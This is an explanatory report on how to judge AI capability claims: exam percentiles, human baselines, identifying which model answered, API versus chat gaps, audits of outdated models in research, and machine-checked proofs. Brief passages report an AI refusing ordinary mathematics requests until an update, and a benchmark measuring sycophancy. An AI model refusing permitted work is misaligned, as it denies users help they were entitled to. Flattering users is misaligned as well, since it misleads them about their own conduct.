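The drop on the written half matters most in the table because writing is closer to lawyers' daily work than answering multiple-choice questions. On that half, GPT-4 did worse than about 85% of the people who passed. The lower two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve and use one state's pass rate, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. The downward trend is much more reliable, since each row leaves out more of the weakest candidates.

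Martínez also questioned the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got an average of 75.6% of the questions right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. The essay scores are less reliable. Official graders are trained, work from a detailed rubric and practise on 30 essays until they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues, lawyers with no reported training in bar grading, graded GPT-4's essays themselves by comparing them with "good" answers published by Maryland. The scores those answers had received are unknown. The graders also knew at first that a machine had written the essays, although they later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, who scored them as high or higher. If the true essay score was nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th.

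The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion when he first published it, as VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported in 2023. They had acknowledged in their paper that essay grading varies somewhat, but argued that the variation was unlikely to be large enough to overturn the finding that GPT-4 passed. Martínez agrees that it passed, since a score 28 points over the pass mark leaves plenty of room for grading error. He also calls it an impressive improvement over GPT-3.5, which was at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers. They disagree about the "top 10%" claim, which holds only when GPT-4 is compared with a sitting full of people who had failed before.

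Even a comparison with only the people who passed favours the model. They had no professional reason to aim much above 270, so some of them could presumably have scored higher. They also worked without books, while GPT-4 had trained on a huge amount of text, which is much like taking the exam with the books open.

### What to ask about any baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should report about its tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its guidance on human baselines, which builds partly on recommendations K. Wei and colleagues published the same year, also works for most other subjects. At a minimum, a report should describe the people and how the company recruited them, give their scores, explain how their test differed from the model's, and state how much time they had and what resources they could use. Better reports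 also describe how the company motivated people and how long they actually spent on a typical question, because bored or hurried people score badly, which makes the model look stronger than it is.

The people a model is compared with have to match the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework for comparing AI systems with people in general, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. That sample would suit a claim about "the average person" but not one about PhDs. Hardly any claims that use school labels come with a baseline from people at that stage of education, but it is possible to collect one. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, researchers recruited high-school students with an average age of 17, current PhD students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. They had up to about five hours and could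 use pen, paper, calculators and dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. With groups like these, one can at least check whether a model's score is closer to the school students' or the PhD students'.

The qualifications of people described as "experts" also need checking. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, 74.4% of the human experts held doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees. The researchers matched people to questions in their own specialities, which many baselines don't do, so this is a good expert baseline, but it isn't a PhD baseline. The percentages also fit a group of 39 people, which would mean that the 17.9% who specialised in physics were only seven people. A small group can give a misleading score by chance, so it is worth doing this arithmetic when a report gives percentages but no headcount.

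Even specialists' scores can vary with the field a question comes from. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example, in which microbiologists get 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. The example also shows how much detail about the participants is enough. They have eight hours and free use of the internet apart from AI tools, and they earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. They spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question, so readers can see that they worked faster than GPQA's outsiders did. These details fit in one paragraph, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit them.

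A human baseline also depends on how a report turns several people's results into one number. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, has one of the most demanding baselines. The researchers recruited 24 specialists and paid them to read up on the topic for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two people tried each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems and the same AI model to write their code, and the best attempt became the baseline. If a single expert solves a task half the time, the better of two independent attempts solves it 75% of the time, so a model that falls short of such a baseline could still be better than the average expert. When the baseline is an average, a model that beats it may still do worse than most of the good experts.

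The people and the model also need to answer the same questions and be marked in the same way. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but it means that human scores from the multiple-choice version are no longer a fair comparison. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad set a good precedent for marking, because the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the students. Martínez would have had much less to question if bar examiners had graded GPT-4's essays blind, along with everybody else's.

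McCaslin and colleagues accept the lack of a human baseline if the company explains it. Recruiting people may be illegal or too expensive, or models may already be so far ahead that a human score wouldn't help. The company should then offer a substitute, such as thresholds that a panel of experts agreed on. The most common substitute is a comparison with other models, but this makes each new model look like a small step from the last, even as models become more capable.

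Companies often report less than this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with the STREAM list. All three contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. If a report doesn't say who the people were, the model's score may still be useful for comparing it with other models given the same test. The claim that it is "above human level" is best ignored until someone describes the people it was compared with.

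## Finding out which model a user or a study had

A comparison with people also depends on which model took the test, and a product name rarely identifies the model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each offer several models, and which one answers can depend on the user's plan and settings, how many messages they have already sent, and whether they type or speak. Many research papers about "AI" tested a model that was already old or second-best, and some don't give enough detail to identify it.

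### From a product name to a model

In November 2026, ChatGPT's model menu had an entry called GPT-6. The thinking level, ChatGPT's name for reasoning effort, determined which model answered. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol answered at the four levels from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra answered at the fifth, Pro. Two people could therefore both truthfully report using "GPT-6" when only one of them had used Astra.

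People on the free plan and on Go, one of the paid plans, get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of an older family. They can select Think for a harder question, but this only gives Luna more time. So a free user who reports that "even the thinking mode" got something wrong hasn't tested Sol or Astra.

Even a full model name can cover two versions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that the company had tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation, but only in ordinary chat. Work (the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks) and Codex (the coding tool) kept the earlier version under the same name.

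Work and Codex also have their own model menus, with different choices. People on the $20 Plus plan can use Astra there but not in ordinary chat. Notebookcheck reported that after Astra's launch, subscribers still didn't see it in their usual chat window. By late November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was also limited to Work and Codex. Two Plus subscribers who describe what "the latest model" can do may therefore mean different models, depending on which part of the product each uses.

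OpenAI's pages don't always agree. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, with their rollout starting on 8 October. The help page from 21 November lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them instead, as does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* from 2 December. The two later pages are probably the better guide, though help pages can also be out of date. For a free user's complaint from that autumn, the most precise description of the model that the evidence supports is "a Luna model".

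Defaults matter because most people never change them. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that users largely ignored the menu for switching models. A default can also change without any action by the user. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to it.

### What each plan includes

The ChatGPT rows below are based on OpenAI's help pages and cover only ordinary chat. The Gemini rows are based on Google's listed plan limits. The Claude row is older and contains the models that Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested through Claude Pro accounts in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026).

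| Plan | Models | Limits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | GPT-5.6 Luna, also for Think | Unlimited everyday text; separate limits for files, images and data analysis | 2 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | GPT-5.6 Luna, also for Think | Unlimited everyday text; separate limits for tools | 21 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6 Sol, up to High | Limit on the higher thinking levels | 21 November 2026 |
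| ChatGPT Pro | GPT-6 Sol, up to Extra High; GPT-6 Astra at Pro | Weekly limit on Astra | 21 November 2026 |
| Claude Pro | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Not part of the test | March to May 2026 |
| Gemini, no paid plan | Fast; basic access to Thinking and 3.1 Pro | Daily limits that may change often | 2026 |
| Google AI Plus | Fast, Thinking, 3.1 Pro | 90 Thinking and 30 Pro prompts a day | 2026 |
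| Google AI Pro | Fast, Thinking, 3.1 Pro | 300 Thinking and 100 Pro prompts a day | 2026 |
| Google AI Ultra | Fast, Thinking, 3.1 Pro | 1,500 Thinking and 500 Pro prompts a day | 2026 |

The Gemini prompt counts may be out of date, since 9to5Google gives the limit for Google AI Pro as four times the standard limit rather than as a number of prompts. The Claude models have certainly changed, because *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) dates the release of Claude Sonnet 5 to 30 June, five weeks after Wang and colleagues finished testing.

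Gemini's menu has the opposite problem from ChatGPT's, because different names can refer to the same model. In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues matched the Fast and Thinking modes to Gemini 3 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, respectively, so switching between them didn't change the model.

A cheaper plan doesn't necessarily give much worse answers. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna, the free model, than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol, the paid model. Luna therefore gave about a fifth more faulty answers than Sol (38 for every 32). The test covered only factual errors, and the two models may be much further apart on long or difficult tasks.

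### Limits, fallbacks and routing

A single conversation can contain answers from more than one model. KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*, an NPR story from June 2026, reported that free ChatGPT users could send the default model 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one. Plus subscribers could send up to 1,280 messages a day, which matches the limit of 160 every three hours in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

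In June, OpenAI switched free users to a weaker model after ten messages within five hours. In August, it removed the limit on free text chats and made Luna the default, so the model no longer changes after the tenth message. The Decoder described this as more chats but a weaker model.

Even paying users can be switched to another model. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance for Astra automatically moves to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, and anyone who reaches a limit on thinking may continue with another available model. Heavy users are the most likely to reach these limits, and they are often the people who write detailed reviews.

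Products also choose models or settings for reasons unrelated to limits. ChatGPT Business has an option that lets the product add more thinking automatically when the user has selected Instant. Iacono cites Anthropic's statement that requests to Claude Fable 5 could go to the older Opus 4.8 if they triggered a safeguard. Someone who judged Fable 5 by its answers to sensitive security questions might therefore have been partly judging Opus 4.8.

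### Voice modes

ChatGPT's voice mode was the clearest case of a product feature that ran on an older model, until OpenAI changed it in the second half of 2026. When GPT-5.1 was the newest model for text chats, paid voice sessions started on GPT-4o and later switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini, while free users had the mini model from the start, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*. Willison (2026) found in April that voice mode still gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A model's output about itself is weak evidence, but this date fits what OpenAI had told users. Willison thought it wasn't obvious to many people that voice mode used an older model, because they would assume that an AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

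In July, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a set of voice models that use GPT-5.5 in the background, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live*. Since 9 September, voice has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions, and the choice of models depends on the plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The voice model presumably still answers easy questions alone, so a quick spoken answer is poor evidence about Astra, even on a plan that includes it.

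Users could still select the older modes, Advanced and Standard. In November, OpenAI announced in its *Notes de la versió* (2026) that both would retire on 11 December and that nearly everyone who used voice was already using GPT-Live. Live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced until GPT-Live can handle them. A video from early 2026 of ChatGPT failing a simple spoken question may be genuine, but it shows a model from 2024.

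### The same model in a chat window and through the API

Most benchmark scores come from tests run through the API (application programming interface), which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. Most people instead use a chat window, where the company adds hidden instructions and chooses settings that users can't see. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by sending the same prompts through both.

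The researchers compared seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the three Claude models in the table above, and Gemini 3 Flash in its two modes. Six of the nine benchmarks covered general abilities such as school maths and everyday reasoning. To keep the work manageable, the researchers used 858 especially informative questions from the 28,659 in those six. The other three tested social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For sycophancy, the researchers took posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly and wrote a second version of each with the moral roles reversed. A model that takes the writer's side both times is sycophantic.

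The researchers sent each prompt five times between March and May 2026, always in a new chat and a fresh browser profile. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools. They submitted the prompt to the chat window and the API within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when the researchers tested both through the API. The API also gave more consistent results, by 2.1 points on a measure called test-retest agreement, the chance that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong. For a question that a model gets right with probability p, this is

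agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

When p = 0.9, two attempts are both right or both wrong 82% of the time, and in the other 18% one is right and the other wrong. Two users with the same model can therefore get different results on the same question by chance.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat windows' behaviour through the API. They added hidden instructions that had become public, and on two benchmarks they varied the randomness of the answers and the reasoning effort. This changed the results in some cases but didn't reliably close the gap. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves. Companies don't reveal exactly which version answers in a chat window, so the researchers could only match each chat window to the closest model in the API.

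The 3.4-point gap doesn't apply directly to ordinary users. The study tested only paid plans, and ordinary users leave web search on, which may help them with factual questions. The questions were also chosen for how well they distinguish models, so the gap could well be smaller on the full benchmarks, which include many questions that all these models get right. The study does establish that an API score is an imperfect estimate of what a subscriber gets, and that the error is partly systematic.

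### Who pays

When someone says only that they used "ChatGPT", it helps to know how likely they are to be on the free plan. Three figures from 2026 seem to imply very different likelihoods. About 3% of American households paid for AI in February, according to the Bank of America Institute, cited by NPR. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that 32% of the American ChatGPT users surveyed were on a paid plan.

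The figures differ partly because they cover different groups. The 3% is a share of all households, including those where nobody uses AI, and it leaves out plans that an employer or university pays for. The 50 million are subscribers worldwide, about 5% of the 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in August. Zou's 32% is a share of American adults who had used ChatGPT in the past month, and it includes 7% whose work or school pays. In the same survey, the share was 34% for Claude and 18% for Gemini.

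A rough calculation shows that the different groups don't explain the whole gap. In a Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said they used AI to look into things they were curious about. If about half of adults use AI and, as in Zou's survey, 86% of those use ChatGPT and 25% of ChatGPT users pay for it themselves, then about 11% of all adults pay for ChatGPT (0.51 × 0.86 × 0.25 = 0.11). That is still more than three times the household figure. The share of households should be higher than the share of adults, because many households contain several adults.

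The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two sources collected their data. Zou recruited people through Prolific, a website where they take surveys for pay, and adjusted the sample for age and education. That adjustment can't correct for Prolific users spending more time online than other people their age. The bank counted its own customers' transactions and could have missed subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app store. Its data also came from February, four months before the survey, and the market was growing.

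The 5% is the most useful of these figures when a complaint is anonymous and could come from anywhere in the world. It makes it safe to assume the user had a free account, though not if the user is known to be an American programmer.

### What Frontier Lag measured

Researchers record more about their tests than most users do, but often not enough. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 records, of which 18,574 evaluated a model. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

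They measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap between a paper's model and the best one was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated a date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. An estimate that is too late makes a paper's gap look too large, because better models have come out in the meantime. Among the 746 papers that stated their test dates and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report the date may also choose models more carefully, so 3.52 could be too low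 for the literature as a whole. By either figure, the typical study tested a weaker model than the best available, but how much weaker is very uncertain.

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three gaps:

- The *temporal gap* is the time between the release of the tested model and that of the best model available when the test took place.
- The *tier gap* arises when researchers use a smaller model although its maker offers a stronger one of the same generation. An example is testing GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. The audit counts two models as the same generation if they came out within 90 days of each other.
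- The *configuration gap* concerns settings that a paper leaves out, such as reasoning effort, tools and the wording of prompts.

The evidence for the tier gap is weaker than it looks. The audit tested for it only among papers whose model had a stronger model in the same family, so it was bound to find a gap. The result can show how large the gap is in those papers, but not that researchers in general prefer weaker models.

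Missing configuration details are the hardest for a reader to recover. A reader who knows a model's name and date can look up how strong it was, but can't look up a setting that the paper didn't record. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts stated whether that mode was on.

These gaps can compound, as the paper illustrates. If nine shortcomings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 0.95^9, or 63%. At 90% each, only 39% remains. Using numbers from a coding benchmark, Gringras and Salahshoor get about 12% of the best system's capability. They note that the calculation treats the factors as independent, although a good setting in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere. Four of the factors also compare different models, which mixes the effect of the setting with the effect of the model. The 12% shows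 how quickly losses could multiply, but it is not a sound estimate for real studies.

All this would do less harm if papers limited their conclusions to the model they tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general. In an invented example from 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor describe a study that tests GPT-4o mini on diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search, and whose abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the headline could reasonably believe it, because it doesn't name the model, which the abstract's conclusion had already left out.

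### Medical studies

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from the PubMed database for January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records that allowed it, they measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in the study to the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in spring 2026.

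Some increase was inevitable, because a model family that gets no new releases becomes a quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. The average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, and it would have reached 10.92. It actually grew by 0.329. Switching to newer models thus made up for

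(0.753 − 0.329) / 0.753 ≈ 56%

of the ageing. Medical researchers are updating their models, at a little more than half the speed they would need to keep the lag constant.

The most rigorous studies tested some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model that had come out 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The gap reflects trials' greater use of discontinued model families, which 62% of trials named, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies that used a family still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs, so the audit doesn't support the explanation that trials use older models because they take a long time to organise. These numbers are small, as only 58 trials named a model and only 22 of those named one from a family still in development.

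The audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues may make a model look older than it was when a record contains only the product name. It counts "GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT" as a single model family, whose 2,070 records have a median lag of two years, but someone who used ChatGPT in 2025 probably had a newer model than GPT-3.5. Half of the trials gave no version or comparable detail, so this could account for part of their long lag. If so, the trials' main problem would be that nobody can tell which model they tested, which is little better.

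Reporting has improved, at least by a lenient standard. The share of medical records that specify a version, an access date or something similar rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. Iacono applied a stricter standard to 40 papers and reports from all fields, published between July 2025 and July 2026. Only seven identified the exact dated version or something equally precise.

In those 40 papers, the newest model tested had been out for a median of 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. A recent paper may still have tested old models. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old. Only three of the 40 papers clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor model. Iacono picked the papers by hand for variety, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and nobody else checked the selection.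 The figures therefore illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

### When the age of a model matters

None of the three audits shows that older studies are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor say that using an older model doesn't make a study's findings false, and they didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, which might fail in the same way. In Iacono's terms, a report of what GPT-4o scored in September 2024 stays true, but a present-tense claim about "large language models" can become false when a better model comes out.

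How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what it is about. Iacono expects scores, rankings and claims about what AI can or can't do to go out of date fastest, along with findings about refusals, speed and cost. Patterns of error may persist even when scores improve. Findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot, often last longer. Nobody has tested this proposal yet, but there is some support for the first part. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The test conditions also changed, so the difference isn't entirely due to the newer model.

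Claims that AI can't do something are easier to overturn than claims that it can. If an old model passed a test fairly, AI can pass that test, whatever newer models do, whereas a failure shows at most that this model failed with those settings. But a product feature that worked last year may not work now, because the company can withdraw the model or change its settings.

A few details in a paper's methods section are usually enough to judge how dated its results are. The most useful is the model identifier that the researchers sent to the API. Wang and colleagues list theirs, and one of them, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, includes the version's date. Another, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, is less useful by itself, since "latest" usually means that the company can replace the model behind the name. The next most useful details are the date of the test, the reasoning effort and any tools. Gringras and Salahshoor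 propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, that covers these and more.

A reader can often narrow down a missing test date. If a paper submitted on 1 June 2026 names gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, the researchers must have run the test in the three months between those dates, and the best public models of that period are the right comparison. This may not work if the paper gives only a product name. Suppose it says "the free version of ChatGPT, June 2026" and the researchers asked 50 questions in one sitting. Under the limits that NPR reported, the default model would have answered the first 10 and a weaker one the other 40, so the score would not measure either model alone.

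## Judging claims about models that outsiders cannot use

Knowing which model produced a result is of limited use if nobody outside the company can run it. In 2026 this applied to many of the most impressive results. The company either hadn't released the model, had released a version with fewer functions, or had given access only to selected users. Some public models also depend on software that most users don't have for their best scores. Outsiders can still check a good deal, especially if the result is a mathematical proof.

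### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students from more than 100 countries. Contestants get three problems on each of two days and write proofs that can run to several pages, for up to seven points per problem, according to Scientific American. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each reported scoring 35 of the 42 points, just enough for a gold medal, with systems that the public couldn't use. The official graders marked Google's answers, whereas OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its own. Google's score is therefore better verified, but both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the training could check them for errors.

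MathArena, a project that tests public models on new competitions, got very different results on the same problems. The best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Grok 4 got 11.9%, or about 5 points, and quotes Musk calling the gold-level result "borderline trivial for AI". That month, a subscriber who complained that AI couldn't do Olympiad problems and a Google researcher who replied that it could would both have been right, because they had access to different models.

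Preparation may explain part of the 22-point difference between Google's two systems. Google gave the gold-level version extra training on multi-step reasoning, more time to think, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on approaching the contest. According to the post, this is far less specialised preparation than the students get, which seems fair. But the extra preparation makes the gold-level score a poor guide to what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do for an ordinary user.

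The systems reached the public slowly and in a changed form. In August 2025 Google released a faster variant, Deep Think, on its most expensive plan, and rated it at bronze level on the same problems. OpenAI planned to let mathematicians test its model, but didn't expect the main improvements to appear in commercial products for several months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. Rerunning the 2025 problems on a later model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solutions are now on the web and may be in its training data, so a fair rerun needs new problems of the same difficulty.

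### Restricted versions

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. It also offers one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI reduced the cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra for the public. A company can therefore truthfully report a result that its customers can't reproduce with what appears to be the same model.

Cost can also make a result hard to repeat, even for someone with access to the model. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, when it used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography.

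Tests of a restricted version can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose the unrestricted version solves 80 of 100 security tasks. The public version refuses 50 of them and solves 80% of the rest, so it solves 40. A tester who counts refusals as failures would conclude that the public version has half the ability, although it solves the same share of the tasks it attempts. The 40 is the right number for a customer who needs the work done, but someone worried about misuse needs the 80. A report should therefore give the number of refusals separately.

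Safeguards can also change without a new model name. One user quoted by thezvi found Astra "basically unusable" for mathematics at first because it refused his requests, but found it good after an update.

### One model with two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came out on the same day, 3 September 2026. The higher one is from the provider's adapter, a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the text the model keeps in view. The ARC Prize Foundation later tested two GPT-6.2 models in the same two ways, and thezvi reproduces the scores and costs:

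| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, for $5,500 | 98.2%, for $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, for $24,200 | 100.0%, for $4,100 |

On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Changing the harness raised the newer model's score by 29.7 points, about four times as much. Sol, the cheaper model, did better with the adapter than Astra did without it, so a headline based on those two scores would wrongly rank Sol above Astra.

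The standard harness is the better basis for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. The adapter is a better guide to what a developer could achieve with OpenAI's tools, and in Astra's case it cost a sixth as much. Neither score measures how Astra handles an unfamiliar task in an ordinary ChatGPT window, where the software around the model differs from both test setups.

Organisations that get models before release can run such tests when outsiders can't. Every, a company with about 30 people, tries new models early on its own coding, writing and design work. Nobody on the team loved GPT-6.2 Astra. They found it a step back for writing and complained that it stopped too soon when building software. These judgements reflect taste as much as measurement, but they cover everyday work that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't. The developer chooses who gets early access, so it helps to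 know whether a tester was free to publish criticism, as Every evidently was.

### Checking a proof without the model

A proof is the easiest result to check without access, because its correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that

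if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, but no proof that a person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking by fixed logical rules, without the statistical guesswork of a language model, so this isn't simply one AI judging another's work. Programmers have also written several kernels in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

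A claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" can still be weaker than it seems. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any such claim. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarises them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

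The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.
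- Several kernels accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy that can't run any hidden code.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and commands needed to repeat the checks. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 GB of memory. Sutherland, who is at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That would be worrying if his log were the only evidence, but the kernels produce the verdicts, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

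Buzzard's first question was harder to answer for an earlier result. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Outside checkers accepted the Lean proof, but mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people wanted.

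It also can't show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful, but other people had already solved the problems.

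### The 722 manuscripts and the exponential time hypothesis

The results in OpenAI's largest release of mathematics are much less certain than the Riemann proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, so it almost immediately changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 (2.4%). The share with errors is probably higher, because reviewers had barely started.

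About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but expects errors, some possibly serious, among those that nobody has formalised. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven good papers would still be a fine output for a person, but the count of 722 manuscripts gives a misleading idea of how much mathematics they contain.

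On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of simple rules. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm would grow more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c. Hundreds of published results assume that no such algorithm exists.

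The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the article does, though still enough to refute the hypothesis, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out. Readers therefore can't rely on the Lean version to confirm the article's exact bound.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found a nearly identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* adds that no person had yet worked through all the material. Two companies finding nearly the same proof is some reassurance, but an outside check would be better. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old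 Computer Science Theory* reports that researchers had not independently confirmed the proofs by the end of October.

| Result | Checks so far | Model | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | 42% of main results in Lean; three manuscripts withdrawn; expert review incomplete | Unreleased OpenAI model | Unclear, including who chose the questions |
| Disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, 26 October | Both companies report Lean checks; independent review under way at the end of October | Unnamed models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable |
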